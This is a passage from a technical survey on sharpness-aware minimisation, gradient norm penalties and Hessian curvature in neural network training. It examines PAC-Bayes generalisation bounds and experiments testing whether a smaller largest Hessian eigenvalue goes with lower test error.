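An analysis of the first training step suggests a reason. On average over random models, SAM shrinks each eigenvalue of JJᵀ in proportion to the squared prediction error along its eigenvector. Full-batch gradient descent removes the error along the sharpest directions first, so SAM soon has little effect on those eigenvalues. Random mini-batches add a term that can remain large even when the overall error has almost no component along a sharp direction. This fits Novack and colleagues' finding that the penalty works best on small micro-batches, but the analysis covers only the first step of a simplified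 model.

### When the norm is not squared

Zhao and colleagues' penalty, c‖∇L‖, does not square the norm. Its gradient is cHu, where u is the gradient direction, so at any given point it acts like the squared penalty with

γ = c/‖∇L‖

As the gradient shrinks, the effective coefficient grows and the stability limit falls. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the limit is 12.4 when the gradient norm is 1, 5.4 when it is 0.1 and 1.9 when it is 0.01. On a quadratic, standard SAM takes the same steps as this penalty with ρ = c. Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, derived the corresponding limit for standard SAM and found that, unlike gradient descent's, it depends on the gradient norm.

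With a fixed learning rate and an unsquared penalty, training cannot settle exactly at any curved minimum. The penalty's part of each step keeps roughly the same length however close the weights are, so they overshoot. On a quadratic they end up bouncing from side to side at a distance of

ηcλmax/(2 − ηλmax)

from the minimum. Wen and colleagues proved this for full-batch SAM when ηλmax is below 1. They also proved that, from almost every starting point, the bouncing lines up with the top eigenvector. For ½(10x² + y²) with η = c = 0.05, y shrinks to zero while x alternates between about 0.017 and −0.017.

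The squared and unsquared penalties may behave more alike in mini-batch training. Agarwala and Dauphin found that mini-batch gradient norms stayed steady during the first half of SGD training and then fell by a factor of four. With SAM, the norms were very stable, especially at large radii. If the gradient norm hardly changes, c/‖∇L‖ hardly changes either, so the unsquared penalty acts like a squared one with a nearly fixed coefficient.

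### Which measure of curvature SAM reduces

The bouncing also lets SAM move towards flatter minima after it has reached the bottom of a valley. In the valley ½F(z)x², SAM computes its gradient a distance ρ up the wall, so each step changes z by about

−(η/2)F′(z)(|x| + ρ)²

Even when x is almost zero, a push of about (η/2)ρ² times F′ remains. Plain gradient descent has no such push at the bottom.

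Wen and colleagues proved this in general for full-batch SAM. The weights first follow gradient flow until they are close to a connected surface of minima, then drift along it in the direction that lowers λmax fastest. The drift takes 1/(ηρ²) steps multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 1/(ηρ²) is 4,000.

An exact unsquared penalty, computed with a Hessian-vector product, has a weaker effect in this valley. Its push on z is about ηcF′|x|, and the bouncing distance |x| is proportional to the learning rate, so at small learning rates z drifts much more slowly than under SAM with ρ = c. The finite uphill step therefore affects this drift, in addition to the effect on sparsity that Karakida and colleagues found.

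SAM's preference for a low λmax depends on an approximation in its update. Suppose training instead minimised the loss at the uphill point, L(w + ρu), exactly. Near a minimum the gradient norm is negligible, so the excess loss is about ½ρ²uᵀHu, which is smallest when w approaches the minimum along its least curved direction. Wen and colleagues proved that this objective therefore favours minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low, whatever their λmax.

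SAM avoids this outcome because it ignores how the uphill point moves when the weights change. Its bouncing aligns the gradient with the top eigenvector instead. This may be why leaving out the term for that movement lowered test error in Foret and colleagues' experiment, though only if λmax affects test error.

The result also depends on batch size. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM with one example per batch lowers the Hessian trace. When the network fits an example exactly, that example's loss curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. SAM lowers this eigenvalue for each example in turn, and the average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian.

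Neither theorem covers the batches of 128 or so that most experiments use. In a mini-batch with several examples, the gradient need not align with the batch's top eigenvector, so the argument no longer holds. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2024) analysed SAM with random mini-batches and found that this alignment is crucial to how well SAM controls λmax. The full-batch theorem also requires the radius to be small compared with the learning rate, but in practice the two are often of similar size.

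### A stability bound for mini-batches

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a bound that includes the batch size b. They showed that every stable minimum with zero training loss satisfies

λmax ≤ ∛(bΓ/(2ρη²))

where Γ is an upper limit on the expected gradient norm during training. Smaller batches, larger learning rates and larger radii all lower the bound. Doubling ρ lowers it by about 21% if nothing else changes.

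The derivation uses squared error and replaces the network with its linear approximation around the minimum. It also assumes the full-batch gradient is negligible compared with single-example gradients. With b = 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and Γ = 1, the bound is about 50, which is weaker than the ordinary full-batch limit of 20.

Using the formula to choose a radius has two problems. First, Γ may change with ρ. In Wen and colleagues' quadratic example, SAM keeps bouncing at a gradient norm proportional to ρ, and substituting that norm for Γ would cancel ρ from the bound.

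Second, Deng and Pang call a minimum stable if, from any nearby start, the expected loss never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. No curved minimum meets this condition under standard SAM. One step moves the weights a distance of order ηρλ even from a point extremely close to the minimum, so the loss can grow by an arbitrarily large factor. Taken literally, the bound therefore applies to no curved minimum.

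Deng and Pang's experiments better support the effect of the radius. They trained 900 ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models on CIFAR-100, covering five batch sizes and five learning rates. Larger radii consistently went with a smaller λmax, but test accuracy could fall when the radius became too large. Adjusting the radius ρ during training according to the error in SAM's linear approximation lowered λmax further than a fixed radius did.

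### Lowering a bound on the eigenvalues directly

Another approach is to write down a formula that limits λmax and minimise it. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, used a general result about symmetric matrices. For a network with D weights, let μ be the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues and σ their standard deviation. Then

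λmax ≤ μ + √(D − 1) σ

Computing the bound doesn't require the individual eigenvalues, because μ = tr(H)/D and σ² = tr(H²)/D − μ². For the matrix diag(10, 1), μ is 5.5 and σ is 4.5, so the bound is exactly 10, the largest eigenvalue. For diag(10, 10, 1) the bound is 13, because it is looser when several eigenvalues are large. In a network with many weights and only a few large eigenvalues, the bound is close to the square root of the sum of their squares.

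Omae and colleagues worked out formulas for both traces in a two-class classifier with one hidden layer and a cross-entropy loss. The formulas cover linear units and four smooth activation functions: sigmoid, tanh, SoftPlus and GELU. Omae and colleagues show that the bound depends on the size of the weights, the number of hidden units and how nearly perpendicular the training examples are to each other.

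Their second paper, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026), derives the gradient of this bound and uses it as a regulariser. Unlike a pointwise gradient norm penalty, the bound differs between sharp and flat minima, so it can push the weights along the bottom of a valley. Lowering the bound also tends to raise the smallest eigenvalue, which helps training avoid saddle points. In experiments, the method reached minima about as flat as SAM's and outperformed penalising an estimate of the Hessian trace.

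So far the method works only for this one-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy. SAM and GAM need only gradients or Hessian-vector products, and they apply to much larger networks. The formula for tr(H²) also contains a sum over all pairs of training examples, which would take a lot of computation for a large dataset.

With cross-entropy, the Hessian's eigenvalues can shrink because the network has become more certain about its training examples, which has little to do with finding a wider valley. If p is the predicted probability of class 1 and q is the true label, 0 or 1, every term in tr(H) contains either p(1 − p) or p − q. Both factors approach zero as the network becomes confident in the correct answer.

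## What generalisation bounds can be built on flatness (2021–2026)

Lower curvature is useful only if flatter networks also do better on new data. Zhang and colleagues support this link with a generalisation bound, an inequality that gives an upper limit on the population loss in terms of quantities measured on the training set. One of those quantities is R1, the first-order flatness that GAM penalises.

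A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss of a network after random noise is added to its weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that at a flat minimum the noise can be wide while the expected loss stays low, and that wider noise tightens the bound.

### GAM's bound

Take a network with d weights, n training examples and a loss between 0 and M on every example. Add independent Gaussian noise to each weight, with standard deviation

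σ = ρ/(√d + √log n)

The whole noise vector ε then has a length close to ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

E[L_pop(w + ε)] ≤ L(w) + R1(w) + M/√n + C

Here L_pop is the population loss, E is the average over the noise, and C is a complexity term:

C = √( [¼d log(1 + ‖w‖²/(dσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2 log(6n + 3d)] / (n − 1) )

C grows with the number of weights and with their length relative to the noise.

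### How the proof works

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes inequality that Foret and colleagues used for SAM. We choose a distribution P over weights, called the prior, before seeing the training data. With probability 1 − δ, every other distribution Q then satisfies

E_Q[L_pop] ≤ E_Q[L] + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) )

Q is called the posterior and may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, which is chosen without the data, so the bound loosens as training moves Q further from P.

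Foret and colleagues centre Q on the trained weights, with standard deviation σ, and centre P on zero, with standard deviation σ_P. For these two Gaussians,

KL(Q‖P) = ½[(dσ² + ‖w‖²)/σ_P² − d + d log(σ_P²/σ²)]

The best choice is σ_P² = σ² + ‖w‖²/d, which gives ½d log(1 + ‖w‖²/(dσ²)). This choice depends on the trained weights, but P must not depend on them. The proof therefore fixes an infinite list of prior variances in advance and allows the j-th a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so the inequality holds for every variance in the list at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the proof can use one close to the best. This adds only the small terms ¼ and 2 log(6n + 3d) to C.

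Next, the proof bounds the length of the noise ε. Its squared length divided by σ² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which exceeds d + 2√(dt) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t). Setting t = ½ log n makes this bound 1/√n, and the threshold is then at most (√d + √log n)². So ε is longer than ρ with probability at most 1/√n, and those cases add at most M/√n to the average training loss.

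In all other cases, w + ε lies within the ball of radius ρ. The training loss there is at most L(w) + R0(w), where R0 is the worst-case loss increase. The mean value theorem gives R0 ≤ R1, where R1 depends on the gradient norm.

The published bound needs a small correction, because C should be multiplied by M when the loss can exceed 1. The bounded-loss assumption also excludes ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

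### The bound for a typical network

ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. Take ρ = 0.1, a loss between 0 and 1, and an assumed weight norm of 30. Then ‖w‖²/(dσ²) is about 90,000, whose logarithm is 11.4, and

C ≈ √(¼ × 11,200,000 × 11.4 / 50,000) ≈ 25

The loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 25 is vacuous. The assumed norm makes little difference, since a norm of 3 would still give a C of about 19.5. Bringing C below 1 would take about 32 million images, or a radius of about 220, seven times the length of the weight vector.

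SAM's published theorem is even looser, with a complexity term of about 51 for the same network. Foret and colleagues begin their proof by setting aside the case ‖w‖² > ρ²(e^(4n/d) − 1), where the bound holds trivially because it exceeds 1. With the numbers above, every network with a weight norm over about 0.013 falls into this case.

A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly, but flatness has little influence on this one. Halving λmax from 20 to 10 at a quadratic minimum lowers R1 = ρ²λmax from 0.2 to 0.1, but shrinking the weight norm from 30 to 28.7 would lower the bound by the same amount.

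### What the proof discards

Omitting the last step of the proof, which goes from R0 to R1, gives a bound with R0 that is at least as tight. SAM already aims to minimise R0, so the bound with R1 cannot explain why GAM would outperform SAM.

The step from the average loss to the worst case discards much more. Near a quadratic minimum, the noise raises the training loss by ½σ² times the Hessian trace on average, or about

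ρ² · trace/(2d)

In the earlier ResNet-18 example, with a trace of 10,000, noise raises the loss by about 0.0000045 on average. The proof replaces this average with ρ²λmax, which is 0.2 if λmax is 20, or about 45,000 times as large. The largest eigenvalue enters the bound only through this replacement. The PAC-Bayes inequality itself depends on the average loss under noise, and therefore on the trace.

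*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a bound that explicitly includes λmax. Its curvature term, ½dσ²λmax, is the average increase in loss from the noise if every eigenvalue equals the largest. The theorem also covers non-quadratic losses by adding a remainder Bd³σ³/6, where B bounds the third derivatives. For ResNet-18 and noise of total length 0.1, this remainder is about six million times B.

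### From noisy weights to trained weights

GAM's bound limits the loss of a network with noisy weights, whereas people use the trained weights without noise. To close this gap, Foret and colleagues assume that noise does not lower the population loss on average:

L_pop(w) ≤ E[L_pop(w + ε)]

They expect this to hold at the end of training, but not for arbitrary weights. If the population loss is close to quadratic around w, the difference between the two sides is ½σ² times the trace of its Hessian, because the effect of the slope averages to zero. The assumption then holds whenever that trace is not negative. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) instead rearranges the PAC-Bayes inequality into a bound for a single network without noise.

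The two losses are close if the trace is much smaller than d, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that they are close because n and d are large, but a large d only spreads the noise over more weights, and its total length stays near ρ. Their conclusion is therefore plausible, though their reason is incomplete.

The wording of their proposition causes a separate problem. It fixes ρ and the weights first and then draws the training set. Taken literally, this excludes trained weights, which depend on the data. For weights chosen in advance, a bound would not need flatness at all. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

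L_pop(w) ≤ L(w) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

and the added term is only about 0.005 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every posterior at once, so with probability 1 − δ the bound holds for all w, including the trained weights. The proof therefore supports the stronger statement that Zhang and colleagues need. Only ρ has to be fixed in advance, and choosing among six values of it would add just log 6 ≈ 1.8 to a numerator of about 32 million inside C.

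### A PAC-Bayes bound below 1

PAC-Bayes bounds can be nonvacuous even for networks with far more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) showed this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the posterior to minimise the bound, starting from the SGD solution.

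Each weight had its own noise level, which could be high for weights with little effect on the predictions. Dziugaite and Roy also centred the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero, so the bound depended on how far training had moved the weights rather than on their norm.

| Network | Weights | KL divergence | Bound on error | Test error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
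| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 0.503 |

For comparison, the KL divergence in the ResNet-18 calculation is about 64 million. Dziugaite and Roy also used a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes inequality. The square-root form used for SAM and GAM would give a bound of about 0.24 instead of 0.161 for the first network.

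The bounds are still several times the measured error, and they apply to noisy networks. But they show that the SGD solutions lie in large regions of low average error, and that a network that memorised random labels has no comparably large region around it. This supports Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea of flatness as volume. The bounds give little information about λmax, since a single sharp direction contributes little to the KL divergence.

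### Bounds for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training from pretrained weights on a new dataset, and often moves the weights only a short distance. The pretrained weights do not depend on the new data, so the prior can be centred on them. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) derived bounds for this setting, and its Hessian measures tracked the generalisation error across seven fine-tuning methods.

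Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, proved a bound that uses the Hessian trace directly. (They are a different group from Zhang and colleagues, who developed GAM.) Apart from a factor slightly above 1 and a remainder that shrinks faster with n, it is

L_pop(w) ≤ L(w) + √(Mαr²/n)

Here r limits the distance from the pretrained weights, and α is the largest Hessian trace for any allowed weights on any example, including unseen ones. More noise increases the curvature term, which is proportional to σ²α, but lowers the KL divergence, which is at most r²/(2σ²). Choosing the noise level that best balances the two gives the square root in the formula.

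This bound applies to the trained weights without noise. Zhang, Li and Ju expand both the training loss and the population loss in terms of their Hessians, and assume that the Hessian changes smoothly enough for the traces of the two Hessians to stay close. This replaces the assumption that noise cannot lower the population loss. In their tests on fine-tuned networks, the rise in training loss under noise was within 3% of the quadratic approximation, ½σ² times the trace.

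They call the bound non-vacuous because it matches the scale of the generalisation gaps they observed, but this depends on r. With M = 1, 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and their lowest measured trace of 1,728, the square root is about 0.2r, so it is below 1 only if r is under about 5. With 1,396 retina images and a trace of 10,970, it is 2.8r. The true values would be higher, because α is a maximum over weights and examples, while the measured traces are averages over the training set at one setting of the weights.

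Zhang, Li and Ju average the gradients at w + u and w − u, for a random vector u, to reduce the Hessian trace. The first-order effects of the two moves cancel, leaving the effect of curvature. Each step takes two gradients, as in SAM. The table gives the Hessian trace and, in brackets, the test accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-34. Unnormalised SAM is the version that Agarwala and Dauphin studied.

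| Dataset | SGD | SAM | Unnormalised SAM | Two-sided noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 (96.1%) | 2,429 (97.0%) | 2,352 (96.9%) | 1,728 (97.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 (82.8%) | 9,227 (84.0%) | 7,382 (83.7%) | 5,244 (84.9%) |
| Aircraft | 5,471 (60.5%) | 4,499 (62.3%) | 4,298 (61.9%) | 3,678 (63.2%) |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 3,674 (80.0%) | 3,285 (77.0%) | 3,174 (76.9%) | 2,958 (78.1%) |
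| Indoor scenes | 3,629 (76.7%) | 3,159 (77.2%) | 3,072 (76.7%) | 2,737 (78.2%) |
| Retina | 28,607 (62.2%) | 15,444 (65.0%) | 12,068 (64.7%) | 10,970 (67.0%) |

Two-sided noise gave the lowest trace on every dataset and the highest accuracy on five of the six. On Caltech-256, SGD had both the highest trace and the highest accuracy. On all six datasets, unnormalised SAM had a lower trace than SAM but slightly lower accuracy. The trace therefore explains only some of the differences in accuracy between methods.

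### A bound for transformers on Boolean functions

Another way to get a bound is to construct a good network by hand. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, did this for functions of T bits that are weighted sums of parities, where a parity depends only on whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd. They built a small transformer that computes such a function exactly and calculated its weight norm and Hessian trace. For a sum of ω parities of D bits each, the trace is at most of order ωD³.

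They then assume that the trained transformer fits its training data exactly, and that its weight norm and average trace under noise are no larger than those of the hand-built one. The PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built network then also applies to the trained one, even if its weights are unknown.

Training with a penalty on the norm and the trace does not guarantee that this assumption holds, since it could lower one while raising the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore state the assumption separately and check it by experiment. Both the norm and the trace were roughly 100 times lower in their trained networks than in the constructed network.

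For ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 training examples, but this version relies on a measured estimate of how much noise changes the Hessian. Replacing the measurement with a formula raises the requirement to about two billion examples, even though only about a million different 20-bit inputs exist. Like GAM's bound, this one applies to weights with added noise.

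### Flat minima with high population loss

A stronger theorem would guarantee low population loss at every sufficiently flat minimum. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) calls such results minima stability bounds. It shows that, in the learning problem it studies, any bound covering all minima with a trace below a threshold is vacuous if the threshold is high enough.

With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, even an extremely low threshold may not help. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that flatness alone does not ensure generalisation, and that arbitrarily flat networks can fit all the training data. One way to get such a network is to take any network that classifies every training example correctly and scale up its outputs. This makes the network more confident, and so flatter, without changing the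 classes it predicts for new data.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found counterexamples in a much simpler setting, stochastic convex optimisation. The loss on each example is convex, with curvature at most β, so every local minimum is a global one. Gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally in this setting. The paper also uses a very strict definition of flatness, in which the loss is zero everywhere within distance φ of the minimum.

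In their first construction, each of the n training examples is a string of 2ⁿ random bits z. The model has one weight wᵢ for each bit and one extra weight v, and its loss on an example is

½ max(√(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − φ, 0)²

The weight vector has length at most 1, and φ is at most ½. Any given bit is zero in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ bits, the chance that at least one of them is zero throughout the training set is over 63%. The weight for that bit then has no effect on the training loss. Consider two minima:

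- Set that weight to 1 and all others to 0. The training loss is zero and stays zero within distance φ. But the bit is 1 in half of all new examples, where the loss is ½(1 − φ)², so the population loss is at least 1/16.
- Set v to φ and all other weights to 0. The loss is zero on every possible example, so the population loss is zero. But raising v by any amount s increases the training loss by ½s², so the minimum is sharp by this definition.

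At the first minimum, λmax and the Hessian trace are zero, and so are R0 and R1 for any radius up to φ. GAM's penalised loss therefore has its lowest possible value there, even though the population loss is high.

This rules out any general theorem that low training loss and flatness alone guarantee low population loss, whichever of these flatness measures is used. Limiting the weight norm would not help, because all the weight vectors here have length at most 1. A valid theorem must also depend on something else, such as the number of weights, the structure of the data or the path of training. PAC-Bayes bounds are consistent with the example because their complexity term is very large for 2ⁿ weights.

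The example also has flat minima with zero population loss, such as the one where all weights are zero. An algorithm that seeks flatness might therefore still find a good one. Schliserman and colleagues tested this idea first on gradient descent that finds the exact worst point within radius ρ at every step. They proved that after T steps from w₁, with η at most 1/(4β), the average of the weights along the path has a worst-case training loss of at most

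‖w₁ − w\*‖²/(ηT) + 4β max(ρ − φ, 0)²

If ρ exceeds φ by at most about 1/√T, this falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does for ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss. Yet they built a problem where the population loss is at least of order η²(ρ − φ)²T. When ρ − φ is about 1/√T, this lower bound does not shrink with more steps or more data.

Training starts at a minimum with zero population loss, where ordinary gradient descent would stay. The sharpness-aware method moves because the ball of radius ρ extends beyond the flat region. Many points in the ball tie for the highest loss, and in the worst case the method picks a new coordinate at each step. Each step then moves one weight by η(ρ − φ), to a value that raises the loss on half of all new examples but on none of the training examples. The constant in the result is small. With β = 1, η = ¼, φ = 0 and ρ = 1/√T, the proof shows only that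 the population loss reaches about 0.002, while the loss on a single example can reach 0.5.

SAM's approximation has the same guarantee for the ordinary training loss, but it can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. In another construction with φ = 0, its population loss is at least of order η²ρ²T. Schliserman and colleagues also proved an upper limit for SAM. After n steps with a learning rate of about 1/β, and with ρ at most about 1/√n above φ, the expected population loss is at most of order

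β/n + βρ²n

The first term is the rate for gradient descent, and the second is what the uphill step adds. With 50,000 examples and a typical radius of 0.05, ρ²n is 125, so the guarantee is useless. SAM would need a radius of about 1/n, or 0.00002, for this bound to match the rate for gradient descent.

These results do not imply that SAM generalises worse than gradient descent on real networks, where experiments usually favour SAM. The constructions for the two algorithms need about 2ⁿT weights, far more than any real network has, and the one for the exact method also relies on the least favourable choice among tied points. Both constructions cover only radii larger than the flat region, and smaller radii remain an open question.

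## Whether a smaller largest eigenvalue means lower test error (2017–2026)

Theorems don't settle whether a smaller λmax goes with lower test error in real networks. The rescaling argument by Dinh and colleagues gives one reason for doubt, and it applies even to very small models.

### Identical predictions, different curvature

Take a model with two weights that predicts abx for an input x, and train it on one example with x = 1 and a correct output of 1. The squared-error loss is

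½(ab − 1)²

Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. So the largest eigenvalue is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Both models predict x for every input x, so they have the same error on any test set.

Barrett and Dherin used a valley of this shape to show how a gradient norm penalty can select flat minima. If the model is abx, moving along the valley lowers λmax without changing any prediction.

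ReLU networks have the same freedom. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. This rescaling divides the gradient for the incoming weights by α and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by α. The curvatures change by the squares of these factors. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that the right choice of α can make λmax arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian is zero.

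R1, which GAM penalises, has the same problem. With ρ = 0.01, R1 is about 0.0002 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1), which is fifty times larger, although the two models make the same predictions. The pointwise penalty also has this problem away from a minimum. The weights (1.1, 1) and (11, 0.1) both give the prediction 1.1x, but their gradient norms are 0.15 and 1.1.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the volume of the region with nearly constant error, fails in the opposite way, because all minima are equally flat by this measure. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling connects each minimum of such a network to a low-loss region of infinite volume.

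### Can training reach the rescaled minima?

Rescaling proves that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but ordinary training may never reach the rescaled weights. In the example, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it can end at (10, 0.1) only if the two weights start very unequal. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would also be unstable there, because λmax is above 2/η = 20.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological. It also cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 complexity measures, in which sharpness measures best predicted generalisation.

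Another reply, from Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) in *Flatness After All?*, is that rescaling leaves the loss unchanged but changes the weight decay penalty on large weights. The squared length of the weight vector is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so weight decay favours (1, 1), the flatter of the two.

With cross-entropy loss, however, weight decay can favour sharper minima. Consider a classifier with one weight w that gives the correct class of an example probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The curvature of its loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.105 at w = 2 and 0.0066 at w = 5. The predicted class is the same at both weights, but the loss is about 16 times as flat at the larger one because the prediction is more confident. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, therefore argued that weight decay should give sharper solutions that generalise better. He confirmed this for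 logistic regression and several kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Researchers have also designed measures that rescaling does not change. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature of one layer by the size of that layer's weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives a²b², which is 1 at every minimum. In general, relative flatness combines traces of Hessian blocks with products of the weights, and a low value means a flat minimum.

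In *FAM*, Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023) used relative flatness as a regulariser. They explain that the theory behind it splits the generalisation gap into two parts, one that depends on how robust the network's features are and one that depends on how well the training data represent the population. Relative flatness addresses only the first part, so a flat network can still generalise poorly if its training data are unrepresentative.

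These replies partly answer the rescaling argument, but they do not show that λmax matters in trained networks. That requires experiments to test whether networks with a lower λmax tend to have lower test error and, separately, whether lowering λmax by itself reduces test error.

### Lowering λmax without improving accuracy

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) changed several training settings that affect λmax and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. In their main experiments, they trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using batches of 100 or 5,000 images. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, so all the networks fitted the training data about equally well. They estimated λmax on a subset of the training images.

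| Change in training | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | Falls | No gain, sometimes a loss |
| Larger batch and learning rate, same ratio | Falls | About the same |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
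| Batch normalisation, large learning rate | Little change | Rises |

With small batches, the results fit the flat-minimum hypothesis. With large batches, λmax settled near 2/η, so raising the learning rate η reliably lowered it. Beyond some point, however, accuracy stopped improving. With intermediate batch sizes, the results shifted gradually from one pattern to the other.

Kaur and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch runs with similar λmax, and in several cases the small-batch network was much more accurate. This ruled out the possibility that reducing λmax helps only below some threshold that the large-batch runs never reached.

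They also raised the batch size and learning rate together. In one series the batch size went from 100 to 500 images and the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025, which kept the ratio of batch size to learning rate at 20,000. λmax fell, but accuracy stayed about the same. A 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation gave the same result.

SGD's implicit penalty on the variance between mini-batch gradients is a possible explanation. Keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size fixed leaves that penalty unchanged, while a larger learning rate still lowers the stability limit on λmax. SAM's results are also consistent with this explanation, since SAM often works better when its uphill steps are computed on small subsets of a batch. Kaur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

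SAM can also help at large batch sizes. When Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG-11, a larger SAM radius lowered λmax and raised accuracy at both batch sizes, though they ran each of these settings only once. The 32-layer ResNet, like the original VGG-11, benefited only at small batch sizes.

The dropout experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. Dropout rates up to 0.2 slightly improved accuracy, and λmax kept falling at higher rates. With a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.7 gave both a lower λmax and lower accuracy than a rate of 0.1.

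Differences in λmax do not explain how batch normalisation affected accuracy. At a given learning rate, λmax was similar with and without batch normalisation for most settings, but normalisation lowered accuracy at small learning rates and raised it at large ones.

None of these changes affects λmax alone. A very high dropout rate probably harms a network in other ways, which could hide a benefit from lower curvature. But the experiments show that a lower λmax is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher test accuracy, even among ordinarily trained networks. Zhang and colleagues' GAM paper cites Kaur and colleagues' study for the importance of λmax, although the study's findings cast doubt on it. Kaur and colleagues note that their results may not hold for other measures, such as the Hessian trace, which GAM also lowered.

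### Correlations across many networks

A measure that fails in particular comparisons could still predict test error on average. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this across many modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, using measures that rescaling does not affect. They found a clear positive correlation within restricted groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of image augmentations, but it disappeared when they compared all the models together. The correlation was much weaker for vision transformers, even within groups that shared the same augmentation. Shoham and colleagues note that λmax and the generalisation gap were negatively correlated in some cases in this work.

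So a sharpness measure that is invariant to rescaling is not necessarily a good predictor of test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues advise against the general claim that flatter minima generalise better, because the correlation between sharpness and test error depends on the data, the type of network and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

### Why a large eigenvalue may do no harm

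A classical calculation gives one reason to expect a weak correlation. Suppose the population loss has curvature λ in some direction, and the gradients of individual examples have variance c in that direction. With n training examples, the average gradient has variance c/n. An error in the gradient shifts the minimum by that error divided by λ, so the fitted weight has variance c/(nλ²). Multiplying by ½λ gives the average increase in population loss:

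c/(2nλ)

On average, the training loss is lower at the fitted weight than at the best weight by the same amount, so this direction adds c/(nλ) to the generalisation gap. With larger curvature, a given error in the weight raises the loss more, but the data also determine the weight more accurately.

If the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and some further conditions hold, c equals λ. Each direction then adds 1/n to the gap, however sharp it is. If c differs from λ, curvature alone cannot determine the gap. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization and generalization* (2019) raises this objection to Hessian-based measures.

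Shoham and colleagues extend the calculation to training with weight decay. If κ is the weight decay coefficient, a direction with curvature λ counts as λ/(λ + κ), and the sum over all directions is the soft rank:

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The soft rank is roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the weight decay, determine the weights. With κ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 give a soft rank of 1.90. Raising λmax from 10 to 100 increases the soft rank only to 1.91.

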